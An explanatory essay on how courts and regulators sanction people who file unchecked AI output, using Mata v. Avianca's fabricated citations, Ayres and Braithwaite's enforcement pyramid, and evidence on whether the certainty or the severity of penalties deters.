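# Graduated sanctions for careless use of AI by professionals, lay users and intermediaries

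## What counts as careless AI use, and who can be punished for it?

Graduated sanctions are penalties that become heavier when a lapse is more serious or is repeated. Courts, licensing bodies and regulators are working out how to apply them to people who present AI output as reliable without checking it. AI systems sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false content as fact. Hallucinations can end up in medical notes or consultants' reports, but punishment is best documented in the courts, where opponents have every reason to check filings and judges usually give written reasons. Writing for the Free Law Project, a US non-profit that publishes court records, Hicks (2026) put the number of decisions worldwide that involve AI-fabricated material above 2,000 in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Most of these decisions concern people who represented themselves,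 and more than 800 concern licensed lawyers.

### How a model comes to cite a source that does not exist

A language model learns from a huge body of text which strings of words are likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why this produces confident falsehoods even if every training document is true. A model can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but a stranger's birthday is arbitrary, and a model that has seen the date once or never can't tell it from the 364 others that look just as plausible. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most of the tests that developers use give a point for a right answer and nothing for that reply,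 so guessing scores better. The form of a case citation (two names, a volume, a page, a court and a year) is regular, so a model reproduces it easily, but which case starts on page 1339 of volume 925 is as arbitrary as a birthday.

How often AI models give false citations varies a great deal. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. Around 25% were false with the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best release of mid-2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Stronger models now do far better on some material. In the tests of Thai law in *NitiBench+* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, answering from memory, invented only one of the 4,940 statute sections it cited. A litigant asking for US cases would probably see a higher rate, because statutes are a small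 and much-repeated body of text, while US case law runs to millions of decisions. Newer models may also cite more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a study of mathematical answers, found that 2026 models gave far more references than their 2025 predecessors and, without a search tool, more fake ones per answer.

An invented source is the crudest of three errors. In a Nevada case that Liu and colleagues describe, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited the nonexistent "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". Anyone can catch this in a minute on CourtListener, the Free Law Project's free database. A false quotation, which is also a fabricated citation, takes slightly longer to catch because the case is real and the checker has to open it. A plaintiff in Colorado quoted a sentence that does not appear in the cited case, *Chambers v. NASCO*, a leading Supreme Court decision on sanctions.

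The remaining error is citing a real source that does not support the claim, which only a careful reading will catch. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the time limit for an appeal is 30 days. An answer that says yes can cite a genuine rule, but the next provision gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Lawyers made this kind of mistake long before AI, and it can be hard to distinguish from honest disagreement about what a case means. It is also common. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counts 933 of 2,203 court matters involving hallucinations that included a real authority cited for something it does not support. Demir also removed the correct answer from a set of legal multiple-choice questions and added the option "none of these". Six text-generating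 models, mostly cheap ones, picked a wrong authority between 38% and 86% of the time. I expect this error to make up a growing share of the total as invented sources become rarer.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the case to federal court and sought dismissal, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise in that court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, became the lawyer of record while Schwartz kept doing the work. Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* describes what followed almost day by day.

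Schwartz wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the limitation period. His firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. He asked it to argue the point, then for supporting cases, then for more, and it generated them. On 1 March 2023 LoDuca signed the resulting brief under penalty of perjury and filed it. He had checked its style and grammar but had read none of the cases.

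On 15 March Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases cited in the brief, and listed seven that were missing. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the brief. The court also searched for the cases without success, and on 11 and 12 April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions or have the lawsuit dismissed. LoDuca asked for more time and lied that he was on holiday, when it was Schwartz who was away.

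On 25 April LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written. LoDuca attached eight supposed decisions, some plainly just excerpts, and admitted that he could not locate the ninth. Schwartz had already looked for one of the eight, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it, but he didn't disclose this. Reading *Varghese* would have been enough to show that something was wrong, because it begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a passenger's complaint about being denied boarding on an overbooked flight.

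Castel then ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished, and on 25 May the lawyers finally admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT. Schwartz claimed he had used it to "supplement" his research, but at the hearing on 8 June he conceded that it had been his research.

The case contains all three errors. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database behind the worldwide count, lists ten invented authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases for it. On 22 June Castel held the two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty. He also required them to send a letter enclosing his order to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. A sanction under the federal rule may go no further than deterrence requires, and Castel thought a repeat unlikely because the lawyers had clean records and no financial motive, the publicity had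 been heavy, and he believed their remorse. He ordered no extra training, because the firm had already arranged some, and no payment of Avianca's fees, because Avianca had not asked for it. He declined to order an apology because he thought a compelled one would not be sincere.

The cover-up counted for much more than the careless act. Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" had the lawyers come clean after Avianca's reply or after the April orders. The distinction also mattered legally, because a judge in New York's federal courts who raises sanctions unprompted, as Castel did, has to find bad faith. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer gets 21 days to withdraw the filing, and after that unreasonable conduct is enough. Schwartz's sloppy research would not have amounted to bad faith, but his silence about the cases he had failed to find and his misleading accounts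 afterwards did.

The distinction between carelessness and bad faith is less clear in LoDuca's case. Castel held that LoDuca had already acted in bad faith by signing the March brief, because he had made no inquiry at all and knew how unfamiliar Schwartz was with federal law. A complete failure to check can therefore count as bad faith before anyone has lied.

### Degrees of fault

Both men breached Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who presents a paper to a federal court certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a non-frivolous argument for changing it. Citing a fake case meets neither condition. The duty continues after filing, so a person who keeps relying on a paper after learning that it is wrong breaches the duty again. The rule binds self-represented litigants as well as lawyers,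 and in *Business Guides* (1991) the Supreme Court applied the same objective standard to a client who signs. Honest legal error does not breach the duty.

A user is careless if he fails to take reasonable care, for example by not opening a cited case because it does not occur to him that it might be fake. Someone who knows that AI output may be false and passes it on anyway is reckless, and someone who intends to mislead acts in bad faith. Judges do not always follow these distinctions. Judge Castel treated "conscious avoidance", where a person suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it, as equivalent to knowledge, so some conduct that would ordinarily be called reckless counts as bad faith. Federal courts also disagree about how much fault Rule 11 requires. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) found that some judges spared lawyers who had used fake cases unwittingly,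 while many held that even an innocent mistake broke the rule.

The same act can also move up this scale over time. In March 2023, Schwartz could somewhat plausibly say he never imagined that a chatbot would make up a case. A lawyer who says so in late 2026 has had more than three years of published sanctions to learn from, and "reckless" seems to me the fairer word. That word is harder to apply to lay people. Liu and colleagues point to court rulings that self-represented litigants often do not know that AI can fabricate cases, and these litigants rarely have access to paid legal databases.

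New rules may make it harder to plead ignorance. Demir reports a Texas proposal under which signers would represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, which nearly covers all three errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* notes that another state changed its court rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

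### Who can punish whom

The people involved fall into three groups. Licensed professionals, such as lawyers and doctors, have a licence to practise that a professional body can revoke. Lay users, typically self-represented litigants, have no such licence. Intermediaries have a role between the AI's output and its final use, but did not write or file the work alone. They include supervisors, law firms, local counsel who sign for an outside colleague, unlicensed helpers, and the companies that make the tools. One person can belong to two groups. LoDuca, for example, was both a licensed lawyer and the local signatory for someone else's work.

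| Source of the power | Whom it reaches | What it can do | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Courts | Anyone who files, and often the lawyer's firm | Fine, order costs, strike out papers, dismiss claims, punish contempt | A toolmaker who is not involved in the case |
| Licensing bodies | Licence holders only | Warn, require training, suspend, withdraw the licence | Lay users and unlicensed helpers |
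| Contract and negligence law | Professionals, firms and toolmakers, if a client or customer sues | Award damages | Harm to the court itself, or a loss too small to sue over |
| Consumer law | Businesses that sell tools or AI-written work | Stop misleading claims, order refunds or penalties | Private users who sell nothing |

A lawyer can therefore face several of these powers over a single filing, while a self-represented litigant normally faces only the court. Toolmakers mostly answer to their customers and to consumer regulators. Their advertising could matter to both. Demir cites an evaluation that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of queries to commercial legal research tools, some of which were marketed as free of hallucinations.

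English courts can act without an equivalent of the US Rule 11. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, Sharp (2025) relied on the court's inherent power to regulate its own procedures and enforce lawyers' duties to the court.

The available sanctions run roughly from light to heavy:

- Warning: a formal rebuke, in public or in private.
- Striking out a filing: the judge disregards the paper, sometimes with leave to file a corrected one.
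- Fine: a payment to the court, from $250 to $7,500 per lawyer in the federal cases that Rodriguez collected.
- Costs order: the offender pays expenses that the misconduct caused the other side.
- Compulsory training: usually a course on legal ethics or on AI.
- Notice to clients: the lawyer must tell the client, and sometimes others, what happened.
- Removal from a case: the lawyer may no longer act in it.
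- Disciplinary referral: the court reports the professional to the body that controls the licence.
- Suspension: the professional may not practise for a set period.
- Dismissal of the claim: the party loses the case, or that part of it, without a ruling on its merits.
- Contempt: a finding of interference with justice, which can bring a fine or prison.

Courts often combine sanctions. In the English case, a judge ordered a barrister and a law centre to pay £2,000 each and cut the fees they could recover, according to Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced “fake citations” to court*. At a later hearing, the court considered contempt proceedings, according to Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025), a statement by the law centre's own solicitors. Criminal penalties are more severe still. Castel considered the US offence of forging a judge's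 signature but found that it did not apply, because the fake opinions bore no signature or seal.

The order of the list also depends on who bears the sanction. A client can lose a claim because their lawyer filed fake cases, and a lay litigant can lose one over a mistake that would bring a professional only a modest fine. According to Charlotin's database, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint eight days before the *Mata* order, over a filing with two invented cases, and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's fees.

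## What is an enforcement pyramid, and does it work?

Judges who can choose from such a range of sanctions still have to decide where to start and when to move up. The best-known answer comes from business regulation. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposed an enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator starts with persuasion, escalates only if the misconduct continues, and relaxes again once it stops. At the time, some people thought that firms obey the law only under threat, while others thought that most firms respond to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite thought both sides were right about some firms some of the time.

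Their example has six layers. An inspector first tries to persuade the firm to put things right. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. The layers narrow towards the top because most cases should end near the bottom. The shape matters more than the exact steps, which would be different for a bank regulator, for example.

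### Why regulators begin with persuasion

Persuasion takes few resources, while inspectors who prosecute at every opportunity spend their time in court instead of inspecting workplaces. Threats can also discourage people who would have complied without them. Braithwaite had interviewed and observed managers in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, and found some who made expensive improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine an honest taxpayer who misunderstands a rule and claims too much. He resists if the auditor treats him as a cheat, but is more likely to apologise and pay if the auditor assumes he made a mistake.

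Persuasion alone fails with people who take advantage of it. Chester Bowles, who administered US price controls in the Second World War, reckoned that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey as long as the threat to the 5% was credible. This was one man's impression, but it explains why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted penalties in reserve even when most people are willing to comply.

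Enforcement pyramids match the response to the person. A willing person gets explanation and encouragement. A calculating person faces rising penalties until the breach is no longer worthwhile. An incompetent person gets advice, since a fine can't teach him what he doesn't know. Someone who defies both reason and penalties loses his licence, which prevents a repeat rather than just deterring it. The regulator starts at the bottom and sees how each person reacts, so he doesn't have to guess their type in advance. A litigant who doesn't know that a chatbot can invent cases is incompetent in this sense, but he loses that excuse if he files more invented cases after a judge has explained the problem.

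### Why the top has to be believable

A regulator whose only sanction is drastic will hardly ever use it, and everyone knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency that can punish a television station only by taking it off the air. Similarly, where rape carries the death sentence, juries that think this excessive will not convict. A regulator with too few levels of sanction has to overreact to minor breaches or ignore them. Firms can also gain by stalling and bargaining unless the penalty rises while they hold out.

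A severe penalty at the top of the pyramid should make the milder ones work better, provided there is a full range of steps. In an earlier study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and his colleagues identified a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, including a central bank that could take over private banks. Ayres and Braithwaite called such agencies "benign big guns". They admitted that the study could not measure whether these agencies secured more compliance than the others.

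The United Kingdom adopted much of this thinking. A 2005 government review by the businessman Philip Hampton and a later review of penalties by the law professor Richard Macrory led to the Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008, which in effect wrote the pyramid into law. The act created four new civil penalties, giving regulators more options between a warning and a prosecution.

### The game behind the pyramid

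The case for starting gently does not depend on people being good. The political scientist John Scholz reached the same strategy by assuming that firms care only about money. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, treated enforcement as a game between a regulator and a firm that emits sulphur. The firm can comply with the purpose of the rules or evade them. The regulator can be flexible, overlooking technical breaches in return for real reductions, or strict, insisting on the letter of the rules. Scholz's illustrative figures, which Ayres and Braithwaite reprint, are annual:

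| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2m, 100 tons removed | Firm pays $4m, 125 tons removed |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1m, 50 tons removed | Firm pays $3m, 75 tons removed |

If the two meet only once, the firm saves $1m by evading, whatever the regulator does. The regulator removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. So the firm evades and the regulator is strict (the bottom right corner), although both would prefer the top left. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

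Repeated meetings change the result if the regulator plays tit-for-tat, which means starting out flexible and then copying the firm's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had shown in computer tournaments that this strategy does well against many others. The totals here cover ten rounds of a long series in which neither side knows which round will be the last. If the regulator is always flexible, a calculating firm evades every time and the total is 500 tons. If the regulator is always strict, the firm still evades, because complying would cost it $4m a round instead of $3m, and the total is 750 tons. Under tit-for-tat, evasion saves the firm $1m once and then costs it an extra $1m in every later round. So the firm complies, the total is 1,000 tons, and the firm pays $20m instead of the $30m it would pay under constant strictness.

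A tit-for-tat regulator gives a firm that always evades one flexible round, so it removes 725 tons over the ten rounds, only 25 fewer than a regulator that is always strict.

Forgiveness gives an evading firm a reason to comply. Under tit-for-tat, a firm that returns to compliance pays $4m in the first round, while the regulator is still strict, and $2m a round after that. This soon becomes cheaper than continuing to evade at $3m a round. If the regulator never forgives, compliance costs $4m every round, so the firm has no reason to return to it.

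All this depends on the chance *p*, after each round, that the two sides will meet again. Ignoring interest, a firm that always complies can expect to pay 2/(1 − *p*) million dollars in total, and a firm that always evades can expect to pay 1 + 3*p*/(1 − *p*) million. Compliance is cheaper only if *p* is greater than one half. Other figures would move the threshold, but every such game has a value of *p* below which cooperation collapses.

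The model treats each breach as a choice, so a regulator who followed it mechanically would punish an honest slip as evasion. It also leaves out resentment. According to the table, constant strictness would work very well on a firm that went on complying at $4m a round, but Braithwaite's fieldwork suggests that people often stop cooperating when regulators treat them as cheats. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite argued that the agreement between his theory and Scholz's was a reason for confidence, because the two theories started from opposite views of human motives. That agreement makes the strategy more plausible, but field studies are needed to show whether it works in practice.

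### What the tests found

Van der Heijden (2020), in *Responsive regulation in practice*, started with more than 1,000 articles that cite Ayres and Braithwaite's book. Only 30 of them, covering 24 separate cases, directly measured how the approach had performed. According to van der Heijden's summary in Regulatory Frontlines, *Responsive regulation (4)*, the approach did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference or the result depended on how officials applied it. This is weak support for a general rule. The successes include higher tax revenue in Florida and larger energy savings by Chinese firms, but half of the favourable results came without numbers. Many of the studies also took place within five years of the change, perhaps too early to see its full effect.

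Regulators may also rarely do what the theory prescribes. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, measured how firms perceived each move and countermove in their dealings with one enforcement agency. They found little sign of tit-for-tat. Where it did occur, they found slight evidence that it improved firms' behaviour but no evidence that it improved their attitudes. A restorative approach, which tries to repair the harm through dialogue, was linked to better attitudes but not to better behaviour. This fits poorly with Ayres and Braithwaite's expectation that a single strategy would deter calculating firms and preserve the goodwill of the rest.

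Escalation can also make things worse. Mascini and van Wijk (2009) tested the theory's assumptions at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority and warned of a "vicious circle of antagonism". Regulatory Frontlines explains that inspectors who follow the pyramid strictly get tough with firms that are already sceptical, which makes those firms more sceptical. Van der Heijden's review also found that people subject to enforcement tend to see regulators as harsher than the regulators intend.

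The clearest evidence for a cooperative approach comes from the US chemical industry. Earnhart and Glicksman (2015), in *Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement*, surveyed all 1,003 chemical plants with federal limits on the wastewater they discharged into surface waters. They received 267 usable replies and had complete data for 215 plants. They scored each plant's relationship with its regulator from 0 to 7, with one point for each sign of cooperation, such as consistently fair treatment or regular contact with the same official, and counted the plant's audits of its own compliance between 1999 and 2001. Each extra point was associated with roughly a quarter more audits, after allowing for the plant's size, age, type and inspection record.

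This doesn't show that gentle enforcement would reform a badly run plant. More audits don't necessarily mean cleaner water, although Earnhart's earlier work found that audits lead to better compliance. Well-run plants may also get on better with their regulators. Earnhart and Glicksman tested for this reverse influence and did not detect it, but 97% of the plants already described the relationship as generally cooperative, so the study mostly compares very good relationships with fairly good ones. Earnhart and Glicksman also cite contrary findings that Canadian paper mills under a cooperative regime complied less often than American ones, and that the US states best at controlling erosion and sediment pollution tended to be highly coercive.

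Braithwaite also cites a 2016 review of corporate crime deterrence by Schell-Busey and colleagues as evidence that responsive regulation works. The review covers corporate deterrence in general, so it is more relevant to whether regulators need several kinds of measures than to whether they should use them in the pyramid's order.

### Critics and replies

Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, argues that the pyramid owes much of its popularity to convenience. Inspectors liked a theory that endorsed their professional autonomy, and scholars liked a practical tool that avoided political questions about how to regulate capitalism. But gradual escalation proved hard to carry out, because responsibility is often split among several bodies and an inspector who wants to move up a level may need a prosecutor or a court to agree.

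Critics also worry that regulators misread motives. An inspector who finds that a record is missing has to decide whether the manager is hiding something, cutting costs or badly organised. Braithwaite answers that regulators should not decide this at the outset, because most people have both a selfish and a responsible side, and a regulator who begins by assuming good faith is more likely to bring out the responsible one. This is a good answer for the first contact but not for the second, when the regulator has to interpret the person's reaction. Someone who fails to correct an error after a warning may be defiant, or may not have understood what was wrong.

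Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, hypothesizes that the strategy is most likely to succeed where the law matches local morality, including people's sense of who is guilty. This fits fabricated citations well. A self-represented litigant who copied a case from a chatbot in good faith may feel blameless, but Rule 11 holds him to an objective standard, so he may see each step up the pyramid as another injustice.

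Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that the conditions that encourage regulators and firms to cooperate, such as regular, friendly contact, can also corrupt regulators and lead them to side with the firms. They proposed giving an outside group, such as a trade union, access to the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to bring its own case. *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (Parker, 2021) discusses critics who still think that negotiated enforcement hides a real conflict between business and the public. Courts face less risk of this kind of bias, because the opposing party already sees every filing and can ask for sanctions, as long as it has the money and the motive to check.

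Braithwaite has since said that listening is more fundamental to the theory than the pyramid. He has added a second pyramid of rewards and support for good conduct, and suggested that weak regulators escalate by enlisting outside allies. These changes answer some of the objections but make the theory harder to test, since a failed escalation could be blamed on the regulator not listening well enough.

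### Which conditions hold in court

The pyramid needs repeated contact between the enforcer and the regulated person, knowledge of that person's history, discretion to vary the response, and a top sanction that people believe will be used. Courts meet these conditions unevenly.

The pyramid's weakest point when applied to courts is its reliance on repeated contact. The Australian study of 96 regulators found that agencies were more cooperative when they oversaw few firms in a single industry and sent the same inspectors back. Courts deal with a huge and changing public, and a judge may meet a particular filer in only one case. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that in one-off encounters a calculating offender will exploit persuasion every time. They still do not conclude that the state should always punish, because that would cost too much for all but the most serious offences. For lesser ones,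 they suggest, the state may do better to ask people to correct the problem and rely on those who are willing.

A single lawsuit can nevertheless involve several exchanges between judge and lawyer. The lawyers in *Mata* passed up two chances to admit their mistake and were penalised for it. Rule 11 similarly starts gently, by letting lawyers avoid sanctions if they withdraw a challenged filing within 21 days. The pyramid can therefore discourage a cover-up, but it has much less influence on the original careless filing, which the judge sees only afterwards. That carelessness depends more on whether people expect to be caught.

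Scholz's figures illustrate the problem with separate courts. Suppose a firm deals with ten regulators in turn, and each starts out flexible and knows nothing of the others. The firm pays $1m each time and never reaches the round in which it would face a penalty. The same happens when ten judges each give the same filer a first warning. If the judges all start with a heavy penalty instead, they punish people who have made one honest mistake like repeat offenders. A shared register of past sanctions would make these separate encounters more like a repeated game. For lawyers, the licensing body can already do some of this because it deals with the same person throughout a career. A judge who makes a disciplinary referral passes the case to a body that can keep track of past cases and escalate. Self-represented litigants have no equivalent body.

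Judges have discretion over sanctions, but people can respond to an escalating threat only if they can foresee the next step. That is difficult when judges disagree about whether an innocent mistake deserves any penalty. Van der Heijden's review found a similar problem among regulators, where officials with wide discretion and little training or guidance risked being inconsistent and showing favouritism.

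The top of the pyramid is believable for lawyers, because they can lose their licence. Dismissal and contempt are severe enough to deter self-represented litigants, but there are fewer sanctions between a warning and those penalties, especially if the litigant can't afford a fine or a costs order. A judge may then have to choose between doing too little and ending a claim that might have been sound. Van der Heijden's review found that people who know little about the rules are likely to experience escalation as threatening or even as bullying, and many self-represented litigants are in that position.

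## Does the certainty of being caught deter more than the size of the penalty?

People who expect nobody to look up their citations have little reason to fear a penalty, however heavy. The economist Gary Becker put this idea in testable form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that a person breaks a rule when the expected benefit is greater than that of any other use of the same time and resources. Someone who cares only about money complies when *p* × *f* is greater than *g*, where *p* is the chance of punishment, *f* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from the breach.

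Suppose checking the citations in a filing takes $900 worth of a lawyer's time, and one unchecked filing in five contains a fabrication. (A brief with 18 citations would have about that chance of containing one if errors were independent and occurred at the 1.23% rate that Liu and colleagues measured for the best ChatGPT release of mid-2024.) If courts and opponents catch 10% of fabrications, each unchecked filing carries a 2% chance of punishment, and checking pays only if the penalty exceeds $45,000. If they catch 90%, the chance rises to 18%, and checking pays once the penalty exceeds $5,000.

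None of the fines that Rodriguez collected exceeded $7,500 per lawyer. With 10% detection, a $5,000 fine costs a lawyer an average of $100 per unchecked filing, so he still saves $800 by skipping the check. Lost clients and bad publicity add to that cost, but the fine alone would not persuade him to check.

In this formula, a ninefold rise in detection deters as much as a ninefold rise in the fine. Becker showed that this holds only for people who are indifferent to risk. Someone who dislikes risk would fear a 2% chance of losing $45,000 more than an 18% chance of losing $5,000, although both average $900. Rare, heavy penalties should therefore work best on cautious people. They also seem to save resources, because a fine only transfers money, while detection takes staff and time. But many litigants could never pay $45,000, and the few who were caught would face larger fines to make up for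 those who escaped.

Judges have long believed that the certainty of being caught deters more than the size of the penalty. In Becker's model, this is true only if offenders prefer risk, which seems unlikely for most lawyers.

### Caught, or punished?

The criminologist Daniel Nagin offers a more plausible explanation in *Deterrence*. Being caught can bring the disapproval of friends and family or the loss of a job, and such consequences may be far worse than the official penalty. They also begin with the arrest, whatever sentence follows.

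Nagin also narrowed the principle that certainty of punishment deters. That certainty combines the chances of arrest, prosecution, conviction and sentence, and nearly all the evidence concerns arrest. He concluded that the certainty of being caught deters, rather than the severity of the punishment. He added that this evidence does not support mandatory prison sentences. By the same reasoning, it supports checking more filings but not a compulsory minimum fine for each fabrication found.

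For severity, he relied on five studies that he found convincing:

- Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines. The imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive, which they called "the miracle of the cells".
- Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. They compared people who had two strikes with people whom a court had tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. Arrests were about 20% lower in the first group, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.
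- Raphael and Ludwig examined Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, which moved gun cases against people with felony records to federal courts, where sentences were much longer. They found no apparent effect on gun homicide.
- Lee and McCrary looked for a drop in offending in Florida at 18, when people move from juvenile to adult courts and face heavier sentences. The drop was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero.
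- Hjalmarsson found that young American men rated their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached adult age. There was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

Nagin explains this pattern by diminishing returns. He thinks crime falls steeply as sentences first increase from zero, then levels off as they grow longer. A few days in jail can change behaviour when the alternative is no jail time, as in the trial of unpaid fines, but adding years to a long sentence deters little or no further crime. The trial also shows that a certain penalty must be unpleasant to deter, though it need not be drastic.

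Most of the evidence on certainty comes from policing. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols in high-crime places, and total crime calls fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose presence prevents crime, and much less by tracking down offenders afterwards. But visible policing has less influence on some offences. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply while fraud changed much less. A fabricated citation is more like fraud than robbery, since nobody watches a lawyer draft a brief.

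### What speeding fines add

The effect of longer prison sentences is a poor guide to how people respond when a court raises a fine from $1,000 to $5,000. Traffic penalties are a better comparison because they are much closer in size to these fines, and because speeding, like careless use of AI, can be unintentional.

In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler (2020) tracked more than a million cars passing speed cameras in a town near Prague. Drivers were ticketed automatically at 14 km/h over the limit, and the fine rose from about $40 to $85 at a higher speed. The study compared cars just above and just below each threshold to separate the effect of getting a ticket from the effect of a larger fine. A first ticket cut the chance of another by 70%, and the effect lasted at least two years. More than doubling the fine had little further effect, except when road conditions favoured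 speeding.

In Finland, fines for driving more than 20 km/h over the limit depend on the driver's income. Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, found that drivers didn't slow down to stay just under that threshold, even when crossing it would cost them hundreds of euros more. After being fined, however, drivers whose fines were on average €200 larger were 15% less likely to reoffend in the next six months, though the effect had faded by the end of a year. Almost all of it came from richer drivers, who faced the largest increases. Kaila calculated that replacing the income-based fine with a fixed one that had the same overall effect on reoffending would cost the poorest quarter of drivers 40% of a month's net income, compared with about 25% under the existing system. A standard fine for careless use of AI could likewise ruin a self-represented litigant while barely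 affecting a law firm.

Queensland raised its speeding fines sharply in July 2022. For drivers 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, it also raised the licence penalty from one point to three, and drivers can be suspended if they reach 12 points in three years. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) found that reoffending in this group fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%. It found no comparable fall among drivers who faced only higher fines, including some whose fines rose by more dollars. The threat of suspension may therefore deter drivers when higher fines do not, but the 11–12 km/h group also had the largest percentage rise in fines, so the two effects are hard to separate completely.

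The extra points also gave people a reason to blame someone else. Mobile cameras don't always show clearly who is driving, and owners of cars caught by them at 11 or 12 km/h over the limit became more likely to name another person as the driver. There was no such increase where fixed cameras photographed the driver's face. The timing suggests that some of the names were false, though others were presumably genuine. A law firm facing a heavy penalty could similarly be tempted to name a junior employee as the person who skipped the check.

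### When certain punishment disappoints

Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) made punishment certain and swift but did not work everywhere, which suggests that certainty and swiftness are not enough. A judge warned people on probation that every violation would have a consequence. Officers tested them for drugs at random, and a failed test led promptly to a few days in jail, with longer stays for repeat violations. According to Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews trials of social programmes, the original Hawaiian experiment cut rearrests and revocations of probation by more than half. By 2015, 28 states had similar programmes.

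A later randomised trial with 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas found a much smaller effect. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports that police rearrested 40% of the HOPE group and 44% of those on ordinary probation, and courts reconvicted 28% and 26% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. But 30% of the HOPE group missed an appointment with their officer, compared with 44% of the others, and 11% failed to pay their fees and fines, compared with 18%.

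Humphreys and Kilmer (2020), in *Still HOPEful*, objected that the main article on the HOPE trial left out drug use, a planned measure that had improved significantly. They also argued that some results depended on how well each site ran the programme. The drug results came from swabs of only 149 people. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme ratings, took them into account and still rated HOPE "Ineffective".

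HOPE seems to have improved the behaviour that officers monitored closely, without much effect on crime in general. Similarly, if judges check only whether cited cases exist, people will probably make sure that they do, but may take no more care over whether the cases support their claims. The HOPE group also had more recorded violations than the control group, perhaps because officers were looking harder. When a court starts checking citations, its count of fabrications will probably rise at first too, even if filers are becoming more careful.

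### When a fine becomes a price

A small penalty can make things worse even when it is certain. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks, they introduced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) in six of the centres for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Staff already recorded who was late, so parents knew they would be noticed. Late pickups in those centres rose over several weeks to almost twice their earlier level and stayed there after the fine ended. Lateness did not really change in the other four centres.

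Gneezy and Rustichini mainly attribute the rise in lateness to the information the fine gave parents. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents had been cautious about arriving late. They learned from the fine that the worst likely consequence was a small charge. A popular alternative is that the fine turned a moral duty into a service that parents could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment with records for each family in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, and lateness rose again, especially among families who were already often late.

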